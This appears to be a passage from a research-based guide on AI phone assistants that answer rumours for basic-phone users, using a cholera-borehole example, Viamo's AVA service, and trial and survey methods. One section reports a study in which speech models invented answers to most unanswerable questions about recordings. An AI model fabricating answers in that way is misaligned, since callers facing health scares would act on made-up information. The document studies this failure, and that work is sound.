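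A poor connection can make an assistant answer too early. Assistants commonly decide that a caller has finished after a short silence, such as half a second, and audio lost on its way over the internet may leave a gap that sounds like silence. *Scalable Context Orchestration for Serving LLMs Over Voice* (Jiang, Fu and Zhu, 2026) reports tests in which an ordinary system with such losses wrongly interrupted people at a rate of 46%. The rate fell to 0.9% when the system took the state of the connection into account. An assistant that interrupted the trader after "the borehole has cholera" would never hear "is that true?", and might treat the rumour as a fact the trader was reporting. Interruption rates may differ on ordinary phone calls, which lose sound in other ways.

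### Checking a claim inside a recording

A user with a messaging app could forward the stranger's voice note to the assistant and ask whether it is true. The trader, who has a basic phone, could only hold it up to the neighbour's phone, which would make the recording harder to transcribe. Chun and colleagues divide automated fact-checking into four steps and argue that each is harder with speech than with text. In the borehole case, the problems would look roughly like this.

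1. The software has to find the claim. The woman might say that her cousin works at the clinic, that three people came in last night and that everyone knows which water they drink. Software that examines one sentence at a time may find no claim to check, because no single sentence says that the borehole has cholera.
2. It has to find evidence. Misheard names, slang and switches between languages can all spoil the search.
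3. It has to compare the evidence with the claim. "Last night" means little unless the software knows when she made the recording, and a forwarded copy may not show that.
4. It has to explain the result. A recording may contain one true statement and two unresolved ones, so the caller needs to know which of them the assistant is talking about.

Chun and colleagues suggest playing a clip of 3 to 10 seconds alongside a transcript as the explanation. They acknowledge that replaying misinformation could spread it. Describing the statement in a few words seems safer for a caller who can't see the transcript.

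They also tested whether context helps software judge claims, using 1,000 English dialogues. With only the 15 seconds before a claim, the software correctly ranked a randomly chosen pair of one true and one false claim about 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With the whole dialogue, it did so 79% of the time. An assistant should therefore process the whole voice note rather than a sentence the user quotes from it. But even 79% is far too low for the software to declare a health warning true or false without evidence.

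### Answering when the recording contains no answer

If the user asks which borehole the woman meant and she never said, the assistant should reply that the recording doesn't include that information. Nesterenko, Doronicheva and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?*, using recordings of people reading short passages aloud. They put 235 written questions that the recordings did not answer to two systems, a direct audio model and a chain of speech recognition and a text model.

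| Share of unanswerable questions answered anyway | Direct audio model | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of declining to answer | 94% | 87% |
| Told that it may decline to answer | 70% | 68% |

Both systems invented answers to most of the questions, even when they were allowed not to answer. Repeating a question would not have exposed the problem, because the direct model behaved the same way in all ten attempts on 92% of the unanswerable questions. A pattern in the model's internal activity gave a better warning. Given one safe question and one risky one, it ranked them correctly about 77% of the time. An operator who rents a model from another company usually can't see that activity.

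The chain had looked much more reliable when a synthetic voice read the passages. It answered only 11% of 126 unanswerable questions with the synthetic voice, but 66% of the same questions with human readers, whose speech was harder to transcribe. The 2019 Alexa audit used a synthetic voice in a quiet room, so real users may have had worse results than it reported.

Both systems used small, openly available models. The leading models may do much better, but phone services do not necessarily use them. The developers of *FormBharo* rejected any model that could not meet their limits on delay and cost. Jiang and colleagues estimate that a minute of voice costs about 49 times as much to process as the same conversation in text, so an operator who offers free calls has a strong reason to economise. A good result for ChatGPT Voice or Alexa+ is therefore weak evidence that a phone line running on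 a cheaper model would do well.

### Ask Viamo Anything in Zambia

The best-documented AI service for basic phones is Ask Viamo Anything (AVA), which the company Viamo launched in Zambia in May 2023. Callers dial a short number on the MTN network, choose AVA from a menu and speak their question. The service is a chain of programs in which OpenAI's ChatGPT writes the answers. Customers get ten free calls a month.

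According to GSMA, about 36,000 people had asked AVA roughly 614,000 questions by January 2025, or about 17 each. It answered 95% of them, taking three seconds on average. Women made up 59% of users. In one breakdown of 344 users, 37% were under 18 and another 41% were between 18 and 24. The service worked only in English, which about 2% of Zambians speak as their first language, so an older market trader who speaks mainly Bemba or Nyanja is not a typical user.

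Viamo supplied these figures. Callers reported their own age and sex when they first used the line, and neither Viamo nor GSMA checked the answers. Shared phones could also distort the counts.

The 95% figure measures only how often callers got a response, whether or not it was right. Nobody measured the accuracy of AVA's answers about rumours. Viamo's *AI for All* reports 453 "valid answers" to the first 489 questions but does not explain how the company judged validity. For questions about unresolved claims, a high response rate could even be a bad sign if the assistant guesses when it should say that it doesn't know.

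Viamo's *CEO's Annual Letter* presents AVA as an alternative to rumours, since callers can ask it about family planning instead of relying on what they have heard. The letter also cites GSMA's study as independent validation, but GSMA wrote the study in close collaboration with Viamo. The study's evidence that AVA's answers are trustworthy comes from interviews with users, who could not easily check the answers. Some users said they preferred asking AVA to asking their peers, whose answers depended on whom they asked, but a consistent answer can be easier to trust and still be wrong.

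AVA has operated during a cholera outbreak, and Foster-Collins (2024) writes in *From beans to cholera* that it gave reliable information about the disease and its prevention. She wrote for the Global Innovation Fund, which had invested $1.5 million in Viamo, and she cites no test of the answers. General advice on preventing cholera is also much easier to get right than an answer about one borehole.

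Viamo's records don't show how many callers asked about rumours. Of 730 questions that GSMA analysed, 23% concerned health, 21% education and 7% agriculture, and there was no separate category for rumours or news. A question about rumoured cholera in the borehole would presumably count as health. News made up 29% of what callers listened to on Viamo's older line of recorded messages, so people who use the same number for both services may well expect AVA to know the day's news.

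Viamo also filters questions about violence, hatred and other sensitive subjects. This may prevent some harmful answers, but it could also block a caller who says that a crowd is about to attack a man over the poisoning rumour. It could matter a great deal whether that caller gets a referral or only a refusal. Viamo's *Voice AI at population scale* now lists human review, call transfers and "escalation pathways" among the things the company can provide. It says that the safeguards depend on the deployment, but gives no figures for how well they work.

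Users told GSMA that they liked playing AVA's answers aloud to classmates. The classmates hear the exact words, including any hedge, which is an advantage over the retellings that Graeber, Noy and Roth studied. But they may not hear the question, and a reply such as "yes, that can happen" means something different without it. An answer about a rumour should make sense on its own. For example, "I have no test result for the market borehole" is safer to play to a group than "I can't confirm that". About 35% of first questions led to a follow-up, so operators also can't assume that callers will ask for a missing detail.

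### Trials in Tanzania and Nigeria

A randomised trial of AVA is under way in Tanzania, where the service works in Kiswahili. *The Effects of Voice-Based Digital Training and Generative AI on the Self-Employed* (Bhattacharya, Roessler and Tibanywana, 2026) describes the trial, which assigned 3,000 current and aspiring business owners to four equal groups. One group got access to AVA, another got recorded lessons about credit, a third got both and the control group got neither. Participants with AVA could make five free calls a month for six months.

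The researchers aim to interview about 1,200 people afterwards. They will measure borrowing, financial knowledge and confidence in business, and ask AVA's users how useful and trustworthy they found it. The trial runs until December 31, 2026, and its public registration contains no results. Even good results would not show whether AVA handles rumours well, because none of the planned measures concerns them. People in the group with both services had much less access to AVA because of its position in the phone menu, so a caller with an urgent question about water might hang up before reaching it.

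The Nigerian trial has a more relevant safety procedure. PATH's *New trial in Nigeria evaluates voice-based hotline* (2025) describes an AI phone line for community health extension workers, who diagnose and treat patients in places with few doctors. From June 2025, 100 of these workers in Kano and Oyo states were to use it for about 3,000 patient encounters. Medical experts review the transcripts the same day. If they find a dangerous answer, an expert calls the health worker with the correct information, and the worker then has to reach the patient. PATH does not appear to have published results yet.

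A public phone line could use the same procedure, though it would take a lot of work. AVA in Zambia received an average of about 1,000 questions a day, which would take some 33 hours to review at two minutes each. An operator could save time by reviewing only the calls that mention a local danger or accuse somebody. The reviewers would also need to listen to some of the recordings, because if the software transcribed the wrong market name, the transcript could show a sensible answer to a question the caller never asked.

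The trial's results may not carry over to the trader. Health workers have some training and may recognise bad medical advice before acting on it, and the operator knows how to reach them with a correction. A member of the public who calls once from a borrowed phone is much harder to reach.

### Farm, disaster and health lines

Collis and colleagues describe five AI services for farmers in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar, several of which work over ordinary phone lines. In a survey of more than 800 users, satisfaction was higher than for comparable digital farming services. But about a third said the information was not easy to understand, and less educated farmers were more likely to say so. Because 30% of those surveyed had a university degree or similar qualification, this problem could be more common among ordinary farmers.

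Half of the farmers who had not followed the advice said they lacked the money or could not get the supplies. Similarly, a family without fuel could not follow advice to boil water. Farmers often shared what they heard with their peers, so a wrong answer would reach people who had never called. The survey measured satisfaction and reported behaviour, so it can't show how often the advice was right.

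A toll-free line in Pakistan may be the service closest to the borehole problem. GSMA's *Viamo Pakistan* describes how people can call it to ask questions about disasters in Urdu, with content that follows the curricula of the national and provincial disaster authorities. Such content can cover what to do in a flood, but to deal with a rumour that a dam is about to burst, the line would also need someone to provide updates on the dam's condition during the emergency.

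Other organisations offer or plan AI phone lines for narrower groups. Dimagi's *40,000 Health Workers, One AI-Powered Lifeline* describes a call centre for health extension workers in Ethiopia, and Jhpiego is developing a hotline with Viamo for people who care for vulnerable children in Mozambique. A proposal on MIT Solve would give women and girls in Malawi family planning advice in Chichewa, using only material that experts have reviewed.

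Limiting an assistant to reviewed material, as the Malawian proposal does, would stop it from reading out an old news report about the wrong market. But the assistant would also have nothing to say about this borehole until somebody added the health office's latest notice. If the reviewers took three days to approve that notice, the assistant would still be telling callers it had no test result after local radio had announced one.

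## How to test an assistant with the people who will use it

Published audits cannot replace testing an assistant with local rumours and local callers. Some tests take a few days and a set of recordings, while a field trial can take a year and thousands of people. It makes sense to run the smaller tests first, because an assistant that confuses two boreholes in a recording is not ready to take calls from frightened people.

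| Stage | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted calls with recorded local speech | Whether the assistant hears the question and gives an accurate, safe answer | What people make of the answer |
| Listening tests | What people understand, and how sure the assistant sounds to them | What they would ask, or do at home |
| Simulated phone line | How people ask, interrupt and follow up | Whether they would act the same way in a real scare |
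| Randomised field trial | Whether the assistant changes what people believe and do | Rare dangerous errors |
| Monitoring after launch | Rare errors, new rumours and the effects of software changes | What callers would have done without the assistant |

### Collecting the claims

An operator needs claims that people nearby are repeating, and can ask radio presenters, clinic staff, market traders and members of messaging groups to pass on what they hear. Collectors should write down each claim in the speaker's own words and language, with the date, the place and whether anyone says they saw it happen. They should leave out the name of anyone a rumour accuses. Recording everything heard on certain days is better than asking for "rumours", because people would probably remember the wildest ones.

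The test set should include known-false claims, unresolved claims and true claims that spread before anyone confirmed them. *Investigating Misinformation Dissemination on Social Media in Pakistan* (2021) includes an example of the last kind. Audio messages asking people to pray for Mr Rizvi, a leader of the Pakistani party TLP, appeared in a WhatsApp group minutes after he died, and in other groups a couple of minutes later. An assistant would probably have found no confirmation then, but it would have been wrong to deny the news.

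Collectors can't label a claim "true but unconfirmed" on the day they hear it, because nobody knows yet whether it is true. They can only gather unresolved claims and check them again, perhaps after a week and after three months. If one in ten proves true, which is close to the invented figure in the borehole example, they would need about 200 unresolved claims to get 20 true ones.

Two reviewers should write down the best answer the evidence supported on the day the question was asked, and nobody should change it afterwards. On Wednesday, the best answer about the borehole is that nobody has tested it, even if Thursday's test finds cholera. An assistant that said on Wednesday "the borehole has cholera" would have been guessing and should get no credit for being right. Later results can still show whether the interim advice would have protected people, and whether the claims the assistant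 called "probably false" were false as often as that phrase implies.

The operator also has to save Wednesday's search results, or the assistant will find Thursday's notice when it answers Wednesday's question. Saved results aren't enough if a newer model learned the outcome during training, so each new model has to be tested on some new claims.

### Scripted calls with recorded speech

In a scripted test, software plays recorded questions to the assistant and reviewers score the replies. *FormBharo* describes such a test for a voice agent that enrols mothers in a health programme. Five Hindi-speaking women aged 18 to 35 recorded each answer four times: in good conditions, with background noise, with the microphone near or far, and speaking quickly or slowly. The researchers combined the 380 recordings into 960 simulated calls. When the language models worked from transcripts of this speech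 instead of perfect transcripts, the share of form fields they captured correctly fell by up to 41 percentage points.

Scores for the separate parts of the system did not predict how well the whole system completed the form. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 extracted details from perfect transcripts most accurately, at 99.8%, but other models completed more of the form. The speech recognition program with the lowest word error rate of the five tested ranked fourth when the researchers ignored differences that didn't change the meaning. An operator should therefore test whole calls and count only the errors that change the meaning.

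An AI model wrote the lines that the women read out, so the recordings contain few of the false starts and dialect words that a worried caller would use. The operator of a rumour line would do better to tell people the story and let them ask about it in their own words. The speakers should include men, older people and speakers of each main dialect. With 60 claims, three ways of raising each (a neutral question, a leading question and a plain statement) and four sound conditions, the operator would have 720 test calls.

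Reviewers who speak the language can then check whether the assistant identified the right borehole, described the evidence accurately, gave safe advice and avoided repeating an accusation. They need to listen to the audio as well as read the transcripts. The 720 calls cover only 60 claims, so even an assistant that gave no dangerous answers in the test could still give one for about 5% of new claims.

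### What to ask listeners

In a listening test, the operator plays answers over a phone to people from the area and asks them questions. Each person should hear only one wording, chosen at random. A small group is enough to find common misunderstandings. If one listener in ten takes "I found no reports of cholera" to mean that the water is clean, a group of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one such person.

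| Outcome | Question | Good result for the untested borehole |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | "What did it say about the water?" | "Nobody has tested it" |
| Perceived confidence | "How sure did it sound that the water is bad?" | "It wasn't sure" |
| Discernment | "Is this true, is it false, or does nobody know yet?" (asked about several claims) | "Nobody knows yet", with more belief in true claims than in false ones across the set |
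| Protective action | "What will your family drink tonight?" | "Boiled water" |
| Intention to forward | "Will you tell anyone, and what will you say?" | Passes on the advice and accuses nobody |
| Retelling | "Record a message about this for a neighbour" | The message includes the advice and says that nobody has tested the water |

What people intend to tell others is more informative than how many of them intend to tell anyone, because a lower intention to forward isn't necessarily better. In *Towards Misinformation Resilience in Pakistan*, Sohail, Hassan and colleagues (2025) worked with 41 low-income adults, many of whom saw sharing as a duty to warn others. One said, "We send it to each other so that no one falls into trouble." Others kept quiet about doubtful stories for the same reason. If the assistant persuaded the trader to tell nobody about the borehole, the neighbours would not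 hear that they should boil their water.

Two people who don't know which answer the speaker heard can score the retellings by noting whether each recording includes the advice, the lack of a test and the source. A second group of listeners should then hear the recordings and answer the same questions. Graeber and colleagues found that most of the doubt disappears in one retelling, so this group's answers may better predict what the neighbours will believe.

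People's stated plans are weak evidence of what they do. In a later field trial, an interviewer can ask to see the family's drinking water, or the operator can count how many families collect free chlorine tablets.

Local people can also help choose the voice. *Improving Survey Participation in Low-Literacy Populations Through Value-Sensitive Conversational AI* (Maurya, 2026) compared ways of surveying 315 women in rural India. Community health workers suggested polite forms of address and chose among five synthetic Hindi voices. Women answered an average of 89% of the questions with the most fully adapted voice agent, 74% with a plain phone agent, and 46% when a volunteer read out a paper questionnaire.

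The adapted voice may not be the reason women answered more questions. Each volunteer used only one method, with 15 women, and Maurya did not assign the methods at random, so differences between volunteers or villages could explain part of the gap. The women who answered more questions also did not necessarily answer them accurately. The most important question should probably come early, because only 86 of the 315 women answered the last one, though the later questions were also the most sensitive, which could explain some of the drop.

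### Why lower belief in everything is not success

Suppose an operator compares two assistants, and people judge a mixture of true and false claims after using them. The figures are invented.

| | Believe true claims | Believe false claims | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| Assistant A | 40% | 30% | 10 points |
| Assistant B | 60% | 30% | 30 points |

A test that used only false claims would score the two assistants equally, because both reduce belief in those claims by 20 points. But Assistant B helps people tell true claims from false ones, while Assistant A only makes them doubt everything more. With Assistant A, 20 fewer of every hundred people who hear a true warning about their water believe it.

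In *Countering Misinformation on Social Media Through Educational Interventions*, Ali and Qazi (2021) describe a trial with 750 people in low- and middle-income areas of Lahore. Some watched a three-minute video about fake news. Others watched the video and also heard from an interviewer which of three false stories they had judged correctly and how they could have recognised each one as false. The video alone had no significant effect. People who also received the feedback became better at identifying false stories by 0.14 standard deviations, while their performance on true stories did not change significantly.

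The researchers then checked whether people had just learned to say "fake" more often. They replaced the feedback group's answers with random ones that called 75% of stories fake. These random answers scored about as well as the real ones on false stories, but significantly worse than the control group's on true stories. The real participants therefore seem to have learned more than to say "fake" more often. Unlike men, however, women tended to call both true and false stories fake, so an operator should look at women's and men's discernment separately rather than only at the average.

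The first follow-up survey had six false stories and three true ones, so someone who called every story fake would have been right 67% of the time. Using equal numbers of true and false claims, or scoring them separately, would avoid rewarding this.

Discernment can't be scored on a claim until someone establishes whether it is true. Until then, the best answer is "nobody knows yet", so listeners should be able to choose it. This differs from "I don't know", which may only mean that the listener hasn't heard the news.

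### Measuring belief without reading or percentages

Showing stories only as text would exclude many of the people a phone line is meant to serve. Ali and Qazi's interviewers showed each story in print and also played a recording of it, translated into Urdu if necessary. They then asked, "Right now do you think the news is true or not?" They also asked whether people had seen the story before, and included an invented one to measure how often people wrongly said yes. A rumour study needs this check because a caller who has already heard the rumour may respond differently from one who first hears it from the researchers.

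A yes-or-no question doesn't show how sure people are. In *Eliciting Survival Expectations of the Elderly in Low-Income Countries* (Delavande, Lee and Menon, 2017), interviewers gave people aged 45 and over in India ten beans and asked them to put some on a plate to show how likely they were to be alive in one, five and ten years. No beans meant they were certain not to be alive, five meant it was as likely as not, and ten meant they were certain to be. Nearly half of these people had never been to school.

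The interviewers began with a practice question about going to the market within two days and within two weeks. At first, 21% of people put down more beans for two days, even though the two weeks include the two days. After a short explanation, only 20 of 447 still did. People found it harder to see that the beans for opposite outcomes should add up to ten. When asked about winning and losing a board game, only 35% gave answers that added up to ten.

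Wording also affected the answers. People's average estimate of their chance of surviving ten years was 11 percentage points higher when interviewers asked about being alive than when they asked about dying. In a test of the borehole reply, "how likely is it that the water is clean?" and "how likely is it that the water has cholera?" might also get inconsistent answers. Researchers should ask everyone the same question, or vary the wording at random and report both results.

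Ten beans are too coarse for some decisions. Each bean stands for 10%, but boiling the water was worthwhile above a 2% chance of contamination. Two people who both put down no beans could therefore need different advice, so researchers should ask separately what people will drink. *Eliciting probabilistic expectations with visual aids in developing countries* (2011), an experiment in India, found that answers changed little with the number of beans and that more beans made them more precise. *Touching beliefs* compares 20 beans with a touchscreen slider whose pictures change size, but neither works in a phone call. A caller could perhaps count on ten fingers and say the number, but researchers would have to test that.

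Automated calls usually rely on the keypad. In *Using an Interactive Voice Response Survey to Assess Patient Satisfaction in Ethiopia*, Shamebo, Mebratie and Arsenault (2025) recruited 2,415 clinic patients in Addis Ababa and played each a practice question. They then made automated calls to the patients with 15 recorded questions, most of which patients answered by pressing a key from 1 ("very poor") to 5 ("very good"). About 93% picked up, 66% answered at least one question and 43% finished. The system cut off 14% because they pressed wrong keys or took too long. Half of the patients with no schooling answered at least one question, compared with 68% of those with higher education.

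The full survey took about eight minutes, or roughly half a minute per question, so an operator could ask five in under three minutes. Five answer choices are a lot to remember, so it may be easier to ask whether the claim is true, false or not yet known, and then whether the caller is very sure or only a little sure.

A live interviewer can explain a question, but people may try harder to please a person than a recording. According to the review *Mobile Phone Surveys for Collecting Population-Level Estimates in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*, everyone in a Peruvian survey completed the questions with an interviewer, compared with 75% in an automated call. But in the same set of surveys, answers were more consistent on repetition in automated calls (0.86 against 0.69, where 1 is best). *Does mobile phone survey method matter?* describes a way to check locally how the method affects answers.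 Researchers in Bangladesh and Tanzania asked people the same health questions by both methods, seven days apart. Seven days is too long for a rumour, because people may have good reason to change their minds in that time.

### A simulated phone line

A simulated line tests the caller's side of the conversation, which listening tests leave out. People call a test number and ask about a rumour in their own way. Before the software is ready, a hidden operator can supply the replies, a method known as Wizard of Oz. The operator can note whether callers name the borehole, wait for the end of the answer or ask what to do next. Some may just repeat the rumour and expect a response.

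Sohail and colleagues used this method for Pehchaan, an app they designed with participants recruited through trusted contacts in factories and in neighbourhoods that employ domestic staff. In two workshops, participants rejected text-only interfaces and asked for reasons along with a verdict. One person said that a reason "tells me why, so next time I can look for that trick myself". Participants also wanted something they could show to relatives, since they often checked a claim to correct somebody else.

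Fifteen people then tried a version that accepted voice notes and could read its answers aloud. It scored 74 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, and nine of the 15 considered the chat assistant its most valuable feature. A person was playing the part of the AI, so these results don't show whether the software would answer correctly. The workshops also couldn't measure how well participants tell true posts from false ones, since all 12 posts they judged were false.

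A simulated line is also a good way to test how the assistant handles calls involving a crowd about to attack someone, a bad connection or a caller who can't boil water. Actors can make these calls without putting anyone in danger. But people who know they are in a test have little reason to panic, so they may respond more calmly to a simulated cholera warning than to a real one.

### A randomised field trial

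Only a field trial can show whether the assistant changes what people do at home. The trial could give one group the proposed reply, which says that the claim is unconfirmed and gives advice, and the other group the operator's existing recorded messages. Both groups should get the basic advice on safe water. Any difference between them will then be harder to detect, but it would be wrong to withhold that advice.

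If the trader hears the new reply and tells a neighbour in the other group, the two groups become more alike. Researchers can reduce this by assigning whole villages or markets to one reply. Ali and Qazi assigned 150 small areas of Lahore, each 100 metres square, and interviewed five people from different households in each.

Hirshleifer, Naseem and colleagues (2024), in *The spread of (mis)information*, used another method on Baang, a Pakistani phone service where callers record posts and listen to other people's. The service assigned new callers to groups at random, except those who arrived through a forwarded post, who joined the same group as the person who had forwarded it. The main analysis used the call records of all 3,698 users, so nobody dropped out of it.

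One group of callers could hear false posts about Covid-19 until moderators removed them. For a second group, moderators checked every post first and left out the false ones. A third group heard the false posts followed by a correction. Checking posts first reduced the number of daily users by 19%, and callers in that group spent 25% less time listening to official advice on Covid-19. People seem to have disliked the delay, especially after they had posted something themselves. A rumour line could also lose callers if its careful answers take too long, so a trial should measure how often people call as well as what they believe.

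The number of participants depends on the smallest change worth detecting. Suppose 40% of people give safe water to their families after the existing messages, and the operator wants to detect a rise to 50%. For a simple trial that assigns individuals, the number needed in each group, or arm, is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.4 and p₂ is 0.5. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size. The result is 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 people per arm.

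If the researchers assign villages and interview 20 people in each, they need more people, because neighbours hear the same news and tend to answer alike. The intraclass correlation measures this similarity, from 0 for none to 1 for identical answers. With a correlation of 0.05, the sample has to grow by a factor of

1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.95

| Design | People per arm |
|---|---|
| Assign individuals, and everyone finishes | 385 |
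| Assign groups of 20, and everyone finishes | about 750 |
| The same, but half of the people drop out | about 1,500 |

A two-arm trial would have to recruit about 3,000 people. This figure is cautious because it assumes that 20 people per village finish. If the researchers recruit 20 per village and only ten finish, each village contributes fewer similar answers, and about 1,120 people per arm would be enough. Using more villages with fewer people in each also reduces the number of people needed, but it adds to travel costs.

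Researchers can realistically assume that a remote survey will lose half of its participants. About half dropped out of the South African fact-checking trial, and more than half of the Ethiopian patients did not finish their automated call. Ali and Qazi reached 97.5% of their participants about a week later by visiting them at home. Home visits cost more per person, but a trial that used them could start with far fewer people. The Ethiopian survey cost $7.90 per completed call, excluding the cost of recruiting patients in person. At that price, 1,500 completed calls would cost about $12,000.

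Detecting smaller effects takes much larger trials. A rise from 40% to 45% would take about four times as many people to detect. If 3,000 people each called once, an error that occurs once in a thousand calls would appear only about three times, so even a trial of that size is unlikely to reveal much about it.

### Shared phones and missing people

A call record identifies a phone, which a whole family may share, so everyone who uses the same phone in a trial should get the same version of the assistant. Follow-up calls are riskier. If a trader's cousin answers a call that begins "you asked us who poisoned the borehole", the trader could be in trouble. The call should come at a time the person has chosen, and the recording should confirm that it has reached them before it mentions the subject. Shamebo and colleagues used a woman's voice, citing evidence that this raises response rates and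 can help prevent domestic violence.

People who own phones and answer surveys can differ greatly from everyone else. In Bangladesh, 85% to 88% of the people who completed the automated survey in *Improving success of non-communicable diseases mobile phone surveys* were men, and about two-thirds were under 30. Nearly all of Baang's callers were men too. But in a Ugandan survey that dialled random numbers, more than three-quarters of those who finished were women, so an operator can't assume that men will always be overrepresented.

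Recruiting in person at markets, clinics and water points would reach some of the people random calls miss. Researchers should report results separately for women, older people and speakers of each dialect, because good results for young men could hide bad ones for everybody else. They can also interview neighbours who have no phone and can get the assistant's answers only when other people repeat them.

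### Consent by voice

People who can't read a consent form have to hear an explanation and agree aloud or by pressing a key. Ali, Nagarajan and colleagues (2022), in *Remote consent approaches for mobile phone surveys of non-communicable disease risk factors*, tested this in automated health surveys in Colombia and Uganda. Participants heard different explanations and had different ways to agree, such as pressing 1 to take part or 3 to refuse. Afterwards they picked out the survey's purpose from three options, or said they didn't know. About 68% answered correctly in Colombia and 37% in Uganda. Someone guessing among the three would be right a third of the time, so many of the Ugandans may not have understood what they had agreed to.

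None of the explanations worked significantly better than the others. People did better when the question checking their understanding came after several sections of the survey (79% against 54% in Colombia), presumably because they could work out the purpose from what they had been asked, but by then they had already given their answers. It would be safer to check understanding straight after the explanation, and repeat the explanation to anyone who gets it wrong.

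A person who calls about cholera should get the advice before hearing any of this. On a working line, the assistant can answer first and then ask whether researchers may use the call, making it clear that refusing won't affect future calls.

Participants should also know that they are talking to a machine. Maurya did not tell the women or the health workers that the voice was an AI, for fear of confusing people with little experience of the technology, and acknowledges that this limited their consent. The study also lacked formal ethics board approval. For a rumour line, one sentence would cover the main point: "I am a computer program, and I can't test your water."

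### Avoiding new rumours

A study can spread the stories it is meant to examine. Suppose 3,000 people hear an invented story about a borehole and one in ten tells three others. Then 900 people outside the study would have heard it, and the researchers would have no way to find them. The risk is greatest with audio. LUMS's *Understanding the Impact of Digital Literacy on Misinformation in Pakistan* (2026) describes an experiment that played true and false news to people as audio deepfakes, varying both the story and the well-known person whose voice the software imitated. This is a good way to separate the effect of the speaker from that of the story, but a leaked recording could do real damage.

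Researchers can test more safely with rumours that participants have already heard, or with stories about a made-up town. They should play recordings without giving out copies, and ask people to leave their retellings on the study's own line instead of sending them to neighbours. They should never play a real accusation against a living person.

At the end of a test, researchers have to tell participants which stories were false and why. Sohail and colleagues did this in their workshops. The plan for *Countering Deepfake Misinformation Among Low Digital Literacy Populations* (Ali, Qazi and Raza, 2023) goes further. After participants have judged the stories in the first stage, interviewers tell them which were true. The control group then gets the same short lesson on accuracy as the others, before a second stage tests other lessons.

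Debriefing may not undo all of the harm, since people can go on relying on a claim after hearing it corrected. Debriefing is also harder when a claim is unresolved, because the researchers have no answer to give. They can say that nobody knows yet, repeat the safe advice and offer to call back with the result. They should budget for those calls from the start.

### Monitoring after launch

Once the line is open, reviewers should listen to a random sample of calls as well as those that mention a danger or an accusation. Random sampling finds rare errors slowly. If one answer in a thousand is dangerous and the line takes a thousand calls a day, reviewers who listen to 50 random calls a day will find one about every 20 days.

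The operator should run the scripted calls again after any change to the model, its instructions or its voice, since an update that improves one language could make another worse. The operator should also keep a list of unresolved claims callers have asked about, and check each one daily while people are still asking. When the health office publishes its result, the operator has to update the assistant's answer that day and should give the result to callers who asked to hear it.
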